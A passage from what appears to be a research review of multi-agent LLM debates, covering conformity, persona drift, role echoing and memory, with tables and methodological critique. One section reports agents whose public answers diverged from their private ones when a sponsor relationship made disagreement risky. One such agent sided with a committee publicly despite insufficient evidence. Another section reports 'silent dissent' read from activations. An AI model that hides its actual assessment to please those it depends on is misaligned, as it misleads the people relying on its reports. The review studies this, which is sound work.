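| Qwen's rating of its own paragraph, filler → argument | 6.76 → 6.26 | 6.76 → 5.54 |
| Inkling's rating of its own paragraph, filler → argument | 6.99 → 6.89 | 6.99 → 6.79 |

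Opposition made the other agent argue back but had almost no effect on which option it chose, with a difference of 1.3 points, or about four cases in 300. Qwen's rating of its own paragraph fell more than twice as far as in the original debates, even though its peer had been instructed to argue.

These questions have no correct answer, so an agent that keeps its option may be appropriately firm or just stubborn. Qian suggests another explanation, that agents with the same prompt and similar knowledge rarely have anything new to tell one another. Qian recommends giving them different information or tools, which is plausible but untested.

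### Asking for an answer in private

In Qian's debates, the agents' options were hidden from their peers, but nothing made it risky to disagree. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) added such a risk. Two copies of a model discussed a promotion, a political bill or a manuscript submission for five rounds. On each turn, an agent gave a public answer and an off-the-record one, which it was told the other agent would never see. In some versions, the prompt described a relationship that made open disagreement risky for one agent, such as dependence on a sponsor. No prompt told the agents to agree.

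This agent's public and private answers differed in 2.8% of turns without the added relationship and in 39.9% with it. The rate ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some private replies, the agent gave the relationship as its reason. In one, it wrote that it had sided with the committee in public to honour its sponsor's influence, although the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient.

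Added context that supported the agent's own role produced almost no difference between the public and private answers, so a longer or more social prompt was not enough to create a gap. The experiment shows that public agreement can depend on who will see the answer. It doesn't show that the private answer is the agent's real view, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues decline to treat it as one. A promise of confidentiality is also part of the prompt, and a model can respond to it by playing a candid colleague, just as it can play a tactful one in public.

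The problem is greater when the prompt also supplies the private opinion. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) told 16 of 20 agents that they opposed a policy and wanted to fit in. In the group discussion, 64–94% of these agents failed to voice opposition, depending on the model. Without the instructions that encouraged conformity, the range was still 52–92%. But the study classified statements by counting keywords, and it treated neutral statements as conforming. The agents had no opinion of their own to hide, so the result mainly shows which part of the prompt the models followed.

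### Reading a fact that nobody stated

Researchers can examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of relying on what the agent writes. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, did this for agents that gave in to a majority. They first tried to read each agent's preferred multiple-choice letter from its activations as it answered. To test this method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report, so that the stated and preferred letters were known to differ. The method ranked the preferred letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so it couldn't detect even a known difference.

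They then turned to questions that require two steps. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Spain is the intermediate fact, or bridge, and it appears nowhere in the conversation. The experiment went as follows:

1. The agent completed the statement alone, with "Madrid". Only agents that answered correctly went on.
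2. Three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, "Rome".
3. The agent completed the statement again, and Ni and Zou read its activations just before it answered.

If the agent now answered "Rome", they looked for traces of Spain. The other questions had cities or universities as their bridges.

To read the model's internal state, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Each layer of a model passes on a list of numbers, h. A matrix J describes how a small change in h would change the final layer's numbers, on average over many texts. The lens multiplies h by J, rescales the result and applies the step that normally turns the final layer's numbers into token scores. This gives a ranked list of tokens, and those near the top are the ones the model is disposed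 to produce, now or later. The older logit lens applies the last step to h directly, as if every layer represented information in the same way as the final one. Both lenses can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens, so Ni and Zou searched for the first token of each main word in a name.

Their score is the share of readings in which the bridge ranks among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated bridge. A score of 0 means Spain appears no more often than, say, Japan. They fixed the hypotheses and the layers for each model before collecting its test data.

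### What agents that gave in still represented

The table shows how often agents gave in and the bridge score of those that did. In the main experiment, the agent's first answer was visible. In the other two conditions, Ni and Zou replaced it with "(answer submitted)" or left it out, so that the agent answered for the first time after its peers.

| Model | Gave in: answer visible / hidden / absent | Bridge score: visible | Hidden | Absent |
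|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% / 89% / 62% | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% / 73% / 77% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% / 36% / 43% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% / 71% / 60% | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

When agents could see their first answers, those from three models still represented the original bridge while stating the majority's answer. Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters. For Llama, the score was positive but negligible. The logit lens rarely found the bridge among the top 100 tokens on the same readings.

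The scores depend on the cut-off. If only the top 10 tokens count, the score with the answer visible falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. With the top 500, it is between 0.21 and 0.70. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cut-off, the original bridge ranked above the unrelated one in all four models, so it does leave a trace, though usually not a prominent one.

#### Why hiding the answer matters

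In the main experiment, the word "Madrid" was still in the prompt, and a model could have gotten Spain from it. That result therefore doesn't show that these agents still believed the answer was Madrid and only pretended to agree. When the answer was hidden, Spain could no longer have come from that word. This bridge was still readable, so the model must have been able to work it out from the question.

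That result weakens the claim that the agent kept anything. Agents in the "absent" condition also represented the bridge, even though they had no earlier answer to keep. If having committed to an answer mattered, the score should be higher when the agent had answered and the answer was hidden than when it had never answered. This was true only of Gemma. A simpler explanation is that a model computes Spain whenever it reads "the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", whatever it says next.

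Hiding the answer also changed how often agents gave in. Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose from 8% to 89%, so its apparent resistance depended almost entirely on seeing its own answer. Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden. On the questions where Qwen3.5-4B gave in under both conditions, hiding the answer lowered its bridge score by 0.44, so part of the original score came from the visible text.

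Representing Spain is different from believing that the answer is Madrid, because an agent could represent the right country and still have accepted its peers' claim about the capital. Ni and Zou likewise say that their reading shows a represented premise, not a belief.

A score near zero is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator told agents what to answer regardless of their own view, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other models. An agent that has been told what to say may not work out its own answer, so Llama's score of 0.03 doesn't show that it was persuaded.

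A more direct sign of disbelief would be a trace that the model treats its own statement as false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted words related to falsity in Jacobian lens readings. These words were common when an ordinary model processed a false statement. In a model conditioned to accept facts placed in a special tag, false facts in the tag looked like true ones. The same count could help distinguish agents that only go along with the majority from those that accept its answer, although the absence of such words would not prove acceptance.

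### Whether the represented fact affects the answer

A model can represent a fact without using it. To test whether agents that had given in could still use the original bridge, Ni and Zou added the lens's direction for it to the agents' activations. This made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated bridge. In Gemma and Llama, adding the original bridge had no effect, although adding the direction of the answer itself worked in all four models. So the premise was still usable in the smaller Qwen model and probably in the larger one. These tests were exploratory, and Ni and Zou chose the strength of the intervention after seeing the results.

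The null result for Gemma doesn't prove that its bridge is unused, because a single intervention at one point may miss how the model uses it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collova, 2026) also found the Jacobian lens more useful for reading a model's suppressed answers than for changing its output.

Scripted peers that repeat one sentence are easy to control but make an unusual debate, so Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely. On facts the model knew, only Llama had enough agents switch from a right answer to a peer's wrong one for analysis. Those 29 agents had a bridge score of 0.20, compared with 0.03 under scripted peers.

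If agents privately represented better answers than they stated, a vote on the represented answers should be more accurate than a vote on the stated ones. It was not more accurate for any of the four models in the first round after the agents had read each other's answers. For Qwen3.5-4B, the vote on stated answers was right 76% of the time and the vote on represented answers 71%. Represented answers did better only in Qwen3.6-27B's later rounds, when the accuracy of its stated answers fell to 30% and then rose to 44%. Agents following their peers caused hardly any of the fall. Most of the agents that had been right switched to answers that no peer had given, and Ni and Zou could not explain why.

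## How far do personas and long conversations move an agent without new arguments?

Personas and long conversations can both cause prompt-induced drift, which has at least four forms:

- An agent takes on its partner's role. A customer's agent that has just booked a hotel room writes "We look forward to welcoming you".
- An agent returns to the model's default opinion. Two agents with Republican personas discuss a political topic with each other, and both become more moderate.
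- A group loses the question. Agents that should give one answer hand in several.
- An agent follows an instruction about how open-minded to be. It gives up the same belief more readily when its prompt rates it as very open-minded.

Most experiments on drift also let the agents exchange arguments, so a change could still be a response to a good one.

### Customers that start to sound like sellers

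In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer's agent book a hotel room, buy a car or order industrial supplies from a seller's agent that tried to earn as much as it could. Each agent had private goals and tools. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer's agent, which differed in model and reasoning setting, with three sellers, producing more than 2,500 conversations across the 66 configurations.

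They define echoing as an agent abandoning its assigned identity and taking on features of its partner's. GPT-4o read each conversation that ended in a deal, decided whether either agent had written something that better suited the other's role, and marked the first such message. It agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. The exact rates depend on the judge, though, since on another sample GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations and GPT-4.1 found it in 46.2%.

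The headline range for echoing is 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of sale. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% in all three settings, and GPT-5 between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o varied more, from 17% for supplies to 58% for cars. Reasoning models averaged 32.8% and the others 37.7%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. In conversations between a doctor and a patient, most models showed no echoing.

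The first out-of-role message came at turn 7.6 on average, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that instructions have less effect as a conversation gets longer. But most of these conversations ended before turn ten, so turn seven or eight is also when the deal closes. In several of the printed examples, the customer's agent leaves its role by confirming the purchase as hotel staff would. The experiment can't show whether agents leave their role because the conversation is long or because the deal is closing. Adding irrelevant messages before the final offer would test this. If closing the deal is the cause, the first out-of-role message should come later.

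An agent playing a customer may have a good reason to accept a higher price, but no offer gives it a reason to switch roles and start welcoming guests to the hotel. This switch is therefore among the clearest cases of a change without an argument. Its effect on decisions is less clear. In one car sale, the seller asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent replied as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera for a total of $35,000, and the seller accepted, so the customer paid $1,000 less than the seller had asked.

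These agents may not be copying their partners. A hotel clerk would ask "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?", but so would a chatbot. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, perhaps because they were returning to the service role models are trained for. However, the researchers chose the three seller models partly because they rarely echoed, which could also explain the difference. Pairing a customer's agent with a seller that writes only bare offers would help tell copying from training, since any service phrases the customer's agent still used could not have come from the seller.

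Telling the agent that it represented only the customer helped a little with some models and hardly at all with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It worked better to require each reply to name the agent's role in one field and put its message in another, with only the message sent to the partner. This lowered the rate to about 9% for GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Technical problems with the format kept the Gemini models out of this test, so the 9% is not comparable with the 70%. Adding reminders to the agent's earlier messages backfired because agents began copying the reminders into their replies.

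### Back to the model's own opinion

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) generated life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents and had them discuss gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent's entire persona was "You are an American", and its ratings represented the model's default opinion. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated the problem's seriousness from 0 to 10. The ratings were not added to the conversation, so they couldn't influence later replies.

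In the main experiments, which used GPT-3.5, the default agent's position hardly changed. The partisans moved towards that position, mostly in the first round, and they did so even when the default agent was absent. These shifts could be responses to arguments, because an opponent was making the case for the other side.

Pairs of Republican agents are a better test because neither agent had to defend the Democratic view. Both still became more moderate, whereas people who talk to like-minded others tend to become more extreme. The agents may also have moderated because they raised objections to their own side, or because a rating near the end of a scale has more room to move inward than outward. If the ratings moved as much after an equally long conversation about something else, discussing the issue could not be the cause.

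Taubenfeld and colleagues also changed the default opinion by training Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers that a partisan agent had given to political questions. When they ran debates with the same personas, the agents moved towards the new default. This is good evidence that the default matters, but the training also changed the arguments that all the agents wrote. Training only the agent whose ratings count, and keeping its partners' messages fixed, would separate the effect of the default from the effect of the arguments. *Bias in the Mirror* (2024) follows up this work with a more balanced design, in which a model debates two other instances of itself, one that agrees with a statement and one that disagrees.

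### National personas and private answers

In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo agents nationalities and asked them international survey questions, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. They kept only agents whose first private answer fitted their country's survey results. Groups of five then either debated, with each agent defending its view, or collaborated. Afterwards, each agent answered again in private. The table shows the percentage of agents that changed their private answer.

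| Agent's position at the start | After debate | After collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 14.5 | 13.0 |
| One of four who agreed | 31.3 | 27.9 |
| Alone against four | 46.0 | 51.3 |
| Five different answers | 74.4 | 71.5 |

In the top row, about one agent in seven changed its answer although nobody in the group had started with a different one. This row is the closest thing to a no-peer control, but only a partial one, because these agents still read a discussion in which new opinions could come up. The rise down the table could come from peer influence, from differences between the questions in each row, or from both. Five agents can give five different answers only if there are at least five options, and the model's answers to such questions may be less stable anyway. Asking every agent twice without any discussion would give each row its own baseline.

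The agent that spoke first often stated a different opinion from its private one, so no peer's argument could have caused the change. Baltaji and colleagues attribute the change to the mention of the other participants' identities. But the prompt also now told the agent to discuss the question with the group, rather than answer independently. Removing the list of participants while keeping that instruction would show which of the two mattered.

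Agents rarely lost their persona entirely. They claimed a wrong nationality about once in 200 messages when collaborating and much less often when debating. Between 1% and 2% of final answers matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything proposed in the discussion, so no argument in the discussion explains them.

GPT-3.5's instability may not carry over to newer models. Qian's agents rarely changed their answers to questions from the same survey collection, although they had no national personas to maintain. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that conformity depends on the model, the length of the interaction and the size of the majority. It also reports that more developed personas and a reflection step may reduce conformity.

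*PICon* (2026) tests personas with a chain of connected questions that make an agent build on its earlier replies. It checks whether those replies contradict each other, whether they contradict known facts, and whether the agent gives the same answer when asked again. The study questioned eight persona agents and 63 people, and none of the agents did well on all three checks. Repeating a question in this way would have given Baltaji and colleagues a baseline.

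### Debates that lose their question

The authors of the national-persona study had no correct answers to measure against. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, did, and they use the term "problem drift" for a debate whose answer gets worse over time. If M_r is the score of the group's answer after round r, between 0 and 1, then the change in that round is

FOCUS_r = M_r − M_(r−1).

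A debate drifts if these changes add up to less than zero. An exam answer that goes from right to wrong gives −1. A summary whose similarity to a reference text falls from 0.80 to 0.79 gives −0.01, and even that small drop counts as drift.

Three Llama-3.1-70B agents with expert personas debated for seven rounds and voted after each round. For five of the ten tasks, the table shows the percentage of debates that ended with a better or worse answer than they had after the first round.

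| Task | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (reasoning questions) | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| XSum (summaries) | 37.9 | 54.1 |
| WMT19 (translation) | 13.2 | 69.9 |

The extra rounds lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 4.65 points. The high rates for summaries and translations are less alarming, because a small change in wording is enough to lower the score.

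A debate's score can fall even when the agents stay on topic. Eight experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and could assign several faults to each. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45, and what Becker and colleagues call task non-compliance in only 35. Task non-compliance covers both straying off topic and ignoring instructions, such as giving several answers where the task allows one. The experts found none of the listed faults in 29 excerpts.

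In some debates that drift, the agents are plainly responding to an argument. In one, an agent with the persona of an English instructor makes a logical error and the others accept it, which could be a genuine but mistaken revision. A long prompt can't be the cause of the drift, because the agents saw only the previous round and the answer chosen in it. The experiment can't show whether discussion or repeated revision makes the answers worse, because it has no agents that revise their own answer seven times without peers.

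Of 373 MMLU-Pro debates, 49 drifted. Repeating a round that had lowered the score reduced that number to about 36, and adding an agent that gave feedback reduced it to about 40. Both remedies used the answer key to decide when to intervene, and repeating only the bad rounds would help by chance alone. Without the key, only 15% of the alarms from a model monitoring for drift were correct, but repeating the rounds it flagged still cut the accuracy loss from 4.65 to 2.59 points.

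### Instructions to be open-minded

In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, As Sami and colleagues (2025) wrote an agent's beliefs and its willingness to change them into its prompt. The "belief box" lists statements, each with a strength from 1 to 5, and the prompt also sets the agent's openness from 1 to 5. In one of their 46 ethical cases, an insurance professional sells a policy, and the box might state that the sale isn't bad-faith misconduct.

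The equation v′ = v + λa describes a change of belief, where v is the belief's old strength, v′ its new strength, a the force of the argument and λ the agent's openness, between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, an argument with a force of −2 would lower a belief from 5 to 4. The model estimates the new strength itself, without software to calculate it, so an instruction to be very open-minded also hints at the expected number.

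All three models, Llama-3.3-70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini, changed their beliefs more often at higher levels of openness, though GPT-4o-mini did so much less than the others. Higher openness made them more likely to give up a side whether it had won or lost the original human-judged argument, much as Qian's friendly and hostile instructions changed how readily agents agreed.

The agents read a counter-argument, so they may have responded to its content, and the openness instruction may only have changed how much weight they gave it. Qian's filler test could settle this. If a belief weakened just as much when the agents read filler instead of the counter-argument, the instruction alone would explain the change. Asking the agents again without the instruction would show whether the change lasts.

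The belief box also affected how well an agent persuaded others. Agents with a strong belief in the case they were arguing weakened the target's opposing belief more than agents with a weak one. In two of the three models, agents were less persuasive the more strongly they believed the opposite of their case. Bilgin and colleagues did not hold length or tone constant, so a strong belief may have produced better arguments or just more forceful ones.

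In another experiment, one agent with the right or better-supported belief faced one or more peers that shared an opposing belief. All the agents had the highest openness and the strongest belief, and they debated for four rounds. The table shows how often the lone agent changed its belief, in percent.

| Model | Exam questions: 1 peer | 3 peers | Ethical cases: 1 peer | 2 peers | 3 peers | 4 peers |
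|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| Phi-4 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 35.2 | 31.3 | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

In Bilgin and colleagues' experiments, three peers changed fewer beliefs on the exam questions than one peer did, whichever model was tested, and on the ethical cases only Phi-4 gave way clearly more often to a larger group. They still conclude that group size matters and count their peer pressure hypothesis as supported. Their results contrast with Hao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o switched far more often when no peer shared its answer. Bilgin and colleagues told the agent in the prompt that it held its belief very strongly, which may explain the difference. Some beliefs might also have changed without peers, which the researchers could have checked by having lone agents rate their belief four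 times.

### New evidence or only another session

In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) try to measure the difference between revision and drift directly. They study the beliefs of a user who talks to a model over many sessions, not those of a debating agent. They assembled 2,400 scripted histories of 10 to 50 sessions each. In some sessions the user meets new evidence. Others contain no new evidence and are designed to test whether a model would nudge the user towards another view. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the transcripts and estimated what the user believed.

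The Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of evidence sessions in which a model's estimate changes noticeably, minus the share of sessions designed to test nudging in which it does. A model whose estimate changes in 70% of evidence sessions and 20% of nudging sessions scores 0.5. When the models could also consult earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and Llama-3 8B 0.19.

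These scores show how well a model reads a user. Because the user's words are fixed in advance, the scores can't show that the model influences the user, so they don't support Myakala and colleagues' conclusion that current models measurably reinforce their users' beliefs.

Their Drift Coherence Score, a separate measure of resistance to drift, has a flawed formula. It is 1 minus the average similarity in direction between the estimated change and the user's actual change. If the user's belief stays the same, the actual change is zero and the score is 1, whatever the model estimates. If the belief changes and the model follows it perfectly, the score is close to 0.

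The labels also leave out good arguments that contain no new facts. If someone changed their mind because a model pointed out a contradiction in their view, the benchmark would have no evidence to record, and the change would look like drift. To measure influence, researchers would need users who can respond and a comparison between sessions with evidence, sessions with an argument but no new facts, and equally long sessions with neither. The same comparison would work for debating agents, with rounds in place of sessions.

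## Does memory improve debating agents, especially memory they rewrite themselves?

The drift described in the previous section happened within single conversations. Memory can carry a change from one round to the next or from one debate to another, and it carries mistakes as easily as corrections. When questions have an answer key, researchers can at least count whether memory carries over more mistakes or more corrections.

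### A wrong reply in the transcript

Tian and colleagues show a debate about a problem from MATH, a set of competition math problems, in which one agent solves it correctly, then reads a peer's faulty solution and switches to a wrong answer. In a longer debate, that wrong reply would go into every agent's prompt for the next round.

In their simple model of the danger, an agent that reads N wrong replies answers correctly with probability e^(−αN), where a larger α means that wrong replies mislead it more easily. With α at 0.5, the probability is 100% after no wrong replies, 61% after one, 37% after two and 22% after three. If three agents each start with a 60% chance of being right, each is again right about 60% of the time in the next round. A filter that removed one wrong reply whenever there was one would raise this to about 85%.

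This rule makes filtering look better than it is. It leaves out right replies, so removing one by mistake has no effect. Under the rule, an agent always answers correctly once every wrong reply is gone, even if no replies are left and the agent must solve the problem from scratch.

Tian and colleagues propose a remedy, MAD-M², which masks suspect replies before each new round. In one version, an agent marks each reply "yes", "no" or "not sure", and a preset rule determines whether replies marked "not sure" stay. The other version keeps only the reply with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. A common misconception may have low perplexity, so this version could keep a shared error and remove the one reply that disagrees with it.

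The table shows percent accuracy for three agents and two rounds, compared with a vote over six independent replies.

| Test | Model | Vote over six | Plain debate | Masking by agents' judgment | Masking by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.4 | 34.2 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 32.2 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
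| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 88.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 82.2 |

Masking changed these scores by less than three points, about as much as they varied across the five runs for each score. It had a large effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, where the perplexity filter raised accuracy from 71.2% to 80.2%. But the vote scored 82.0% there, so the filter mostly recovered accuracy that the debate had lost. For the two mathematics models, the vote beat every kind of debate in the table, usually with about half as many tokens as a plain debate.

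Both filters found faulty replies more reliably on simple tests such as GSM8K than on hard ones, where wrong replies are more common. Asking agents to judge every reply required more computation, while the perplexity filter cut token use by about 30% because agents had less to read.

### Records of earlier debates

Filtering the transcript can't help much if an agent would make the same mistake alone. Jin and colleagues therefore give each agent records of earlier debates on other questions, as the first section described. They tested this on 211 economics questions, using memory built from debates on 633 others.

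The records also supply a track record for each peer. The software compares a peer's current reply with that peer's replies in the retrieved records and calculates a score:

c = Σ sₖrₖ / Σ sₖ

Here sₖ is the similarity between the current reply and the one in record k, and rₖ is 1 if the old reply was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the peer was right in the first and third records. The score is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6. A score above 0.55 adds a "high confidence" label to the reply, and a score below 0.45 adds a "low confidence" label. Unlike the confidence that agents state in Zhu and colleagues' method, this label depends on past results. It may still reflect the topic's difficulty more than the peer's reliability, because the same topics tend to be difficult for all copies of a model.

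Jin and colleagues tested the system on four sets of questions: hard MATH problems, MMLU-Pro economics, MMLU-Pro engineering, and TruthfulQA. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the vote used for comparison had nine replies. The table shows average accuracy across the four sets, in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 56.5 | 67.2 | 44.3 |
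| Vote over nine replies | 59.3 | 70.6 | 47.6 |
| Plain debate | 57.1 | 77.1 | 48.4 |
| Debate with masking by perplexity | 50.1 | 73.2 | 43.8 |
| Debate with experience memory | 60.7 | 78.0 | 50.5 |

(The published average for masking with Gemma is 44.8, but the four scores behind it average 43.8.)

Masking did worse than plain debate for all three models, and so did the version that relies on the agents' judgment. This weakens the case for masking, but the comparison comes from the designers of a competing method and used an extra round and mostly different tests.

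Experience memory scored highest for all three models, but it led the next best method by only 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1 points. The four tests have 753 questions in total, and Jin and colleagues report no margins of error. Qwen2.5-7B's largest lead over the vote was in economics, where it was seven questions out of 211.

The records and the labels both helped Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. With Qwen3-8B, removing the records from the prompt but keeping the labels raised accuracy from 78.0% to 78.2%. The choice of records also mattered. In a smaller comparison with two models and two tests, plain debate averaged 63.0%, debate with randomly chosen records averaged 63.5%, and the full retrieval method averaged 66.3%.

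A single agent with access to the same memory matched the debate's 72.3% on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B but scored lower than the debate in the three other comparisons. It wrote only one reply, while a debate could use nine. Jin and colleagues didn't test a vote over nine replies written with the memory, so part of the debate's lead may come from extra computation.

The gains were larger on questions where most agents had started with a wrong answer. On such engineering questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.1% with experience memory and 17.4% with plain debate. But Jin and colleagues had selected these questions because most of the first answers in plain debate were wrong. If the debates with memory generated new first answers, some would have started better by chance, making the benefit of memory look larger than it was.

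Comparing the system with and without its labels avoids this problem, because the selection affects both versions alike. On the same engineering questions, agents that were right switched to a wrong answer 25.5% of the time with the labels and 41.0% without them. The labels reduced these switches in nine of the twelve combinations of model and test, and increased corrections in nine. They therefore worked better than the warning Hao and colleagues gave to agents at risk, which prevented good changes along with bad ones.

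In this study, plain debate did unusually well with Qwen3-8B, scoring 82.1% on the MATH problems compared with 67.1% for the vote over nine replies. The cause is unclear because the study didn't test agents revising their answers alone. Qwen3-8B wrote much longer replies than the other models, so a second attempt may have let some agents finish solutions that the 6,144-token limit had cut off.

Jin and colleagues warn that records of mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus, and recommend auditing the memory before using it for anything important. For policy questions, such an audit can't rely on an answer key.

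### Forty-five rounds on carbon markets

In Bailey's Dialectica, agents decide what was worth learning. The seven personas are an academic researcher, a carbon trading advocate, a civil society advocate, an environmental scientist, an indigenous rights advocate, a macroeconomist and a "technology positivist", who expects blockchain and AI to solve most of the problems of carbon markets. All nine topics concern the conflict between cutting emissions quickly and protecting the people whose land carbon projects use. In the first, the agents debate whether large national carbon projects are inherently incompatible with local participation, and in the last, whether rapid deployment justifies imperfect consultation.

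On each topic, the agents gave an opening statement, spoke in five rounds and gave a closing statement. Memory and self-editing worked as follows:

1. Before an agent spoke, the software searched its notes and ranked them by 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × importance. A note marked as highly important counts as 1.0 for importance, and one of low importance as 0.3. A half-relevant note of high importance therefore scores 0.70 and outranks a note with a relevance of 0.9 and low importance, which scores 0.66.
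2. After each round, the agent wrote a private reflection on its own argument and the others'.
3. The model then merged reflections on the same or a similarly worded topic into a summary, with a current view, main insights and strategic lessons.
4. With enough experience, the agent could edit its persona within the limits described in the first section. The permitted fields covered its description and worldview as well as its style.

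No step checks whether a note is true. The prompts instruct agents to base factual claims only on the listed evidence, but that list can include excerpts from their own memory. An unsupported claim made in one debate can therefore be listed as evidence in the next.

Bailey ran the discussions with Qwen3-30B and with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, under five conditions: a baseline, memory alone, memory with web search, memory with self-editing, and all three together. Afterwards, the agents answered broader questions about climate policy, environmental justice, economics and strategy, without web access. The baseline in this test was the plain model with a one-line role and no experience of the discussions.

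GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers from the same persona under different conditions, with the conditions hidden and the order randomized. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, which can be compared only within a column because each column is a separate tournament.

| Condition | Qwen3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1143 | 1094 |
| Memory | 1136 | 1170 |
| Memory and web search | 1110 | 1204 |
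| Memory and self-editing | 1294 | 1234 |
| Memory, self-editing and web search | 1316 | 1278 |

The Elo ratings imply that agents with memory and self-editing should beat the baseline about 70% of the time with Qwen3 and 69% with o4-mini. Elo ratings depend partly on the order of the contests, so Bailey also used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates every agent's strength from all the contests at once. In this model, an agent with strength s₁ wins e^(s₁−s₂) times as often as it loses against an agent with strength s₂. The results are similar: excluding ties, the self-editing agents should beat the baseline about 70% of the time with Qwen3 and 71% with o4-mini.

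#### How much came from self-editing

Self-editing agents are better compared with agents that had memory alone, because both kinds had been through the discussions and answered from the same prompt template. Against memory-only agents, the self-editing agents should win 71% of contests for Qwen3 but only 59% for o4-mini. For o4-mini, memory alone accounts for 76 of the 140 points between the baseline and the self-editing agents.

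In a third tournament, which included both models, memory accounted for an even larger share of the improvement. The o4-mini agents were rated 1173 at baseline, 1376 with memory, and 1451 with memory, self-editing and web search, so memory accounted for 203 of the 278 points gained. For Qwen3, the ratings were 976, 1066 and 1114. Bailey calls context editing the primary driver of the improvement, which fits the results of the first tournament but not this one.

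The results also varied between tournaments. Qwen3 agents with memory rated seven points below their baseline in the first tournament and 90 points above it in the third. Differences of this size between conditions are therefore hard to interpret, although the self-editing agents beat the baseline in every tournament.

More contests can't remove all of this uncertainty. Bailey used about a thousand per tournament, but describes only one series of discussions for each condition and model. If one group of agents happened to write unusually good notes, all its answers would benefit. Bailey estimated margins of error for one of the ranking methods by resampling the contests, but these margins only reflect how the same agents might score in other contests, not how a new group would turn out after its own forty-five rounds.

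The study also didn't test agents that reflected and rewrote their descriptions without reading what their peers wrote, so the results can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of repeatedly elaborating a prompt. More information alone doesn't explain the gain, because web search without self-editing gave no consistent benefit.

### Did the agents learn to argue better or only to sound experienced?

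The judge's instructions gave 35% of the weight to knowledge depth and sophistication, 25% to evidence, 25% to strategic thinking and 15% to stakeholders and equity. Factual accuracy had no separate score but was one of four points under evidence, and the judge received no sources to check it against. The instructions also told the judge to focus on which answer sounded like a "more sophisticated, experienced policy expert".

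An answer can meet that description because its author understands the subject or because it uses the vocabulary of someone who does. The self-editing agents could change both their arguments and how they presented them, and the final prompts Bailey prints show both kinds of change.

The environmental scientist began with three priorities: "ecological integrity above all", rigorous carbon accounting and measurable environmental outcomes. After the ninth topic, all three had been replaced by a list of eight, including "adaptive metrics validation", "iterative governance feedback loops" and "hybrid governance balance". The description of its debating style had changed from one word, "analytical", to a long string of phrases about case studies, hybrid frameworks and context-sensitive metrics.

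The indigenous rights advocate kept its three original priorities but added fourteen more, including "technical precision in policy design" and "hybrid governance models". Its list of preferred evidence grew from eight types to seventeen, but lost historical displacement records. Its worldview no longer mentioned historical injustices. The two agents had started with different concerns but had adopted much of the same language.

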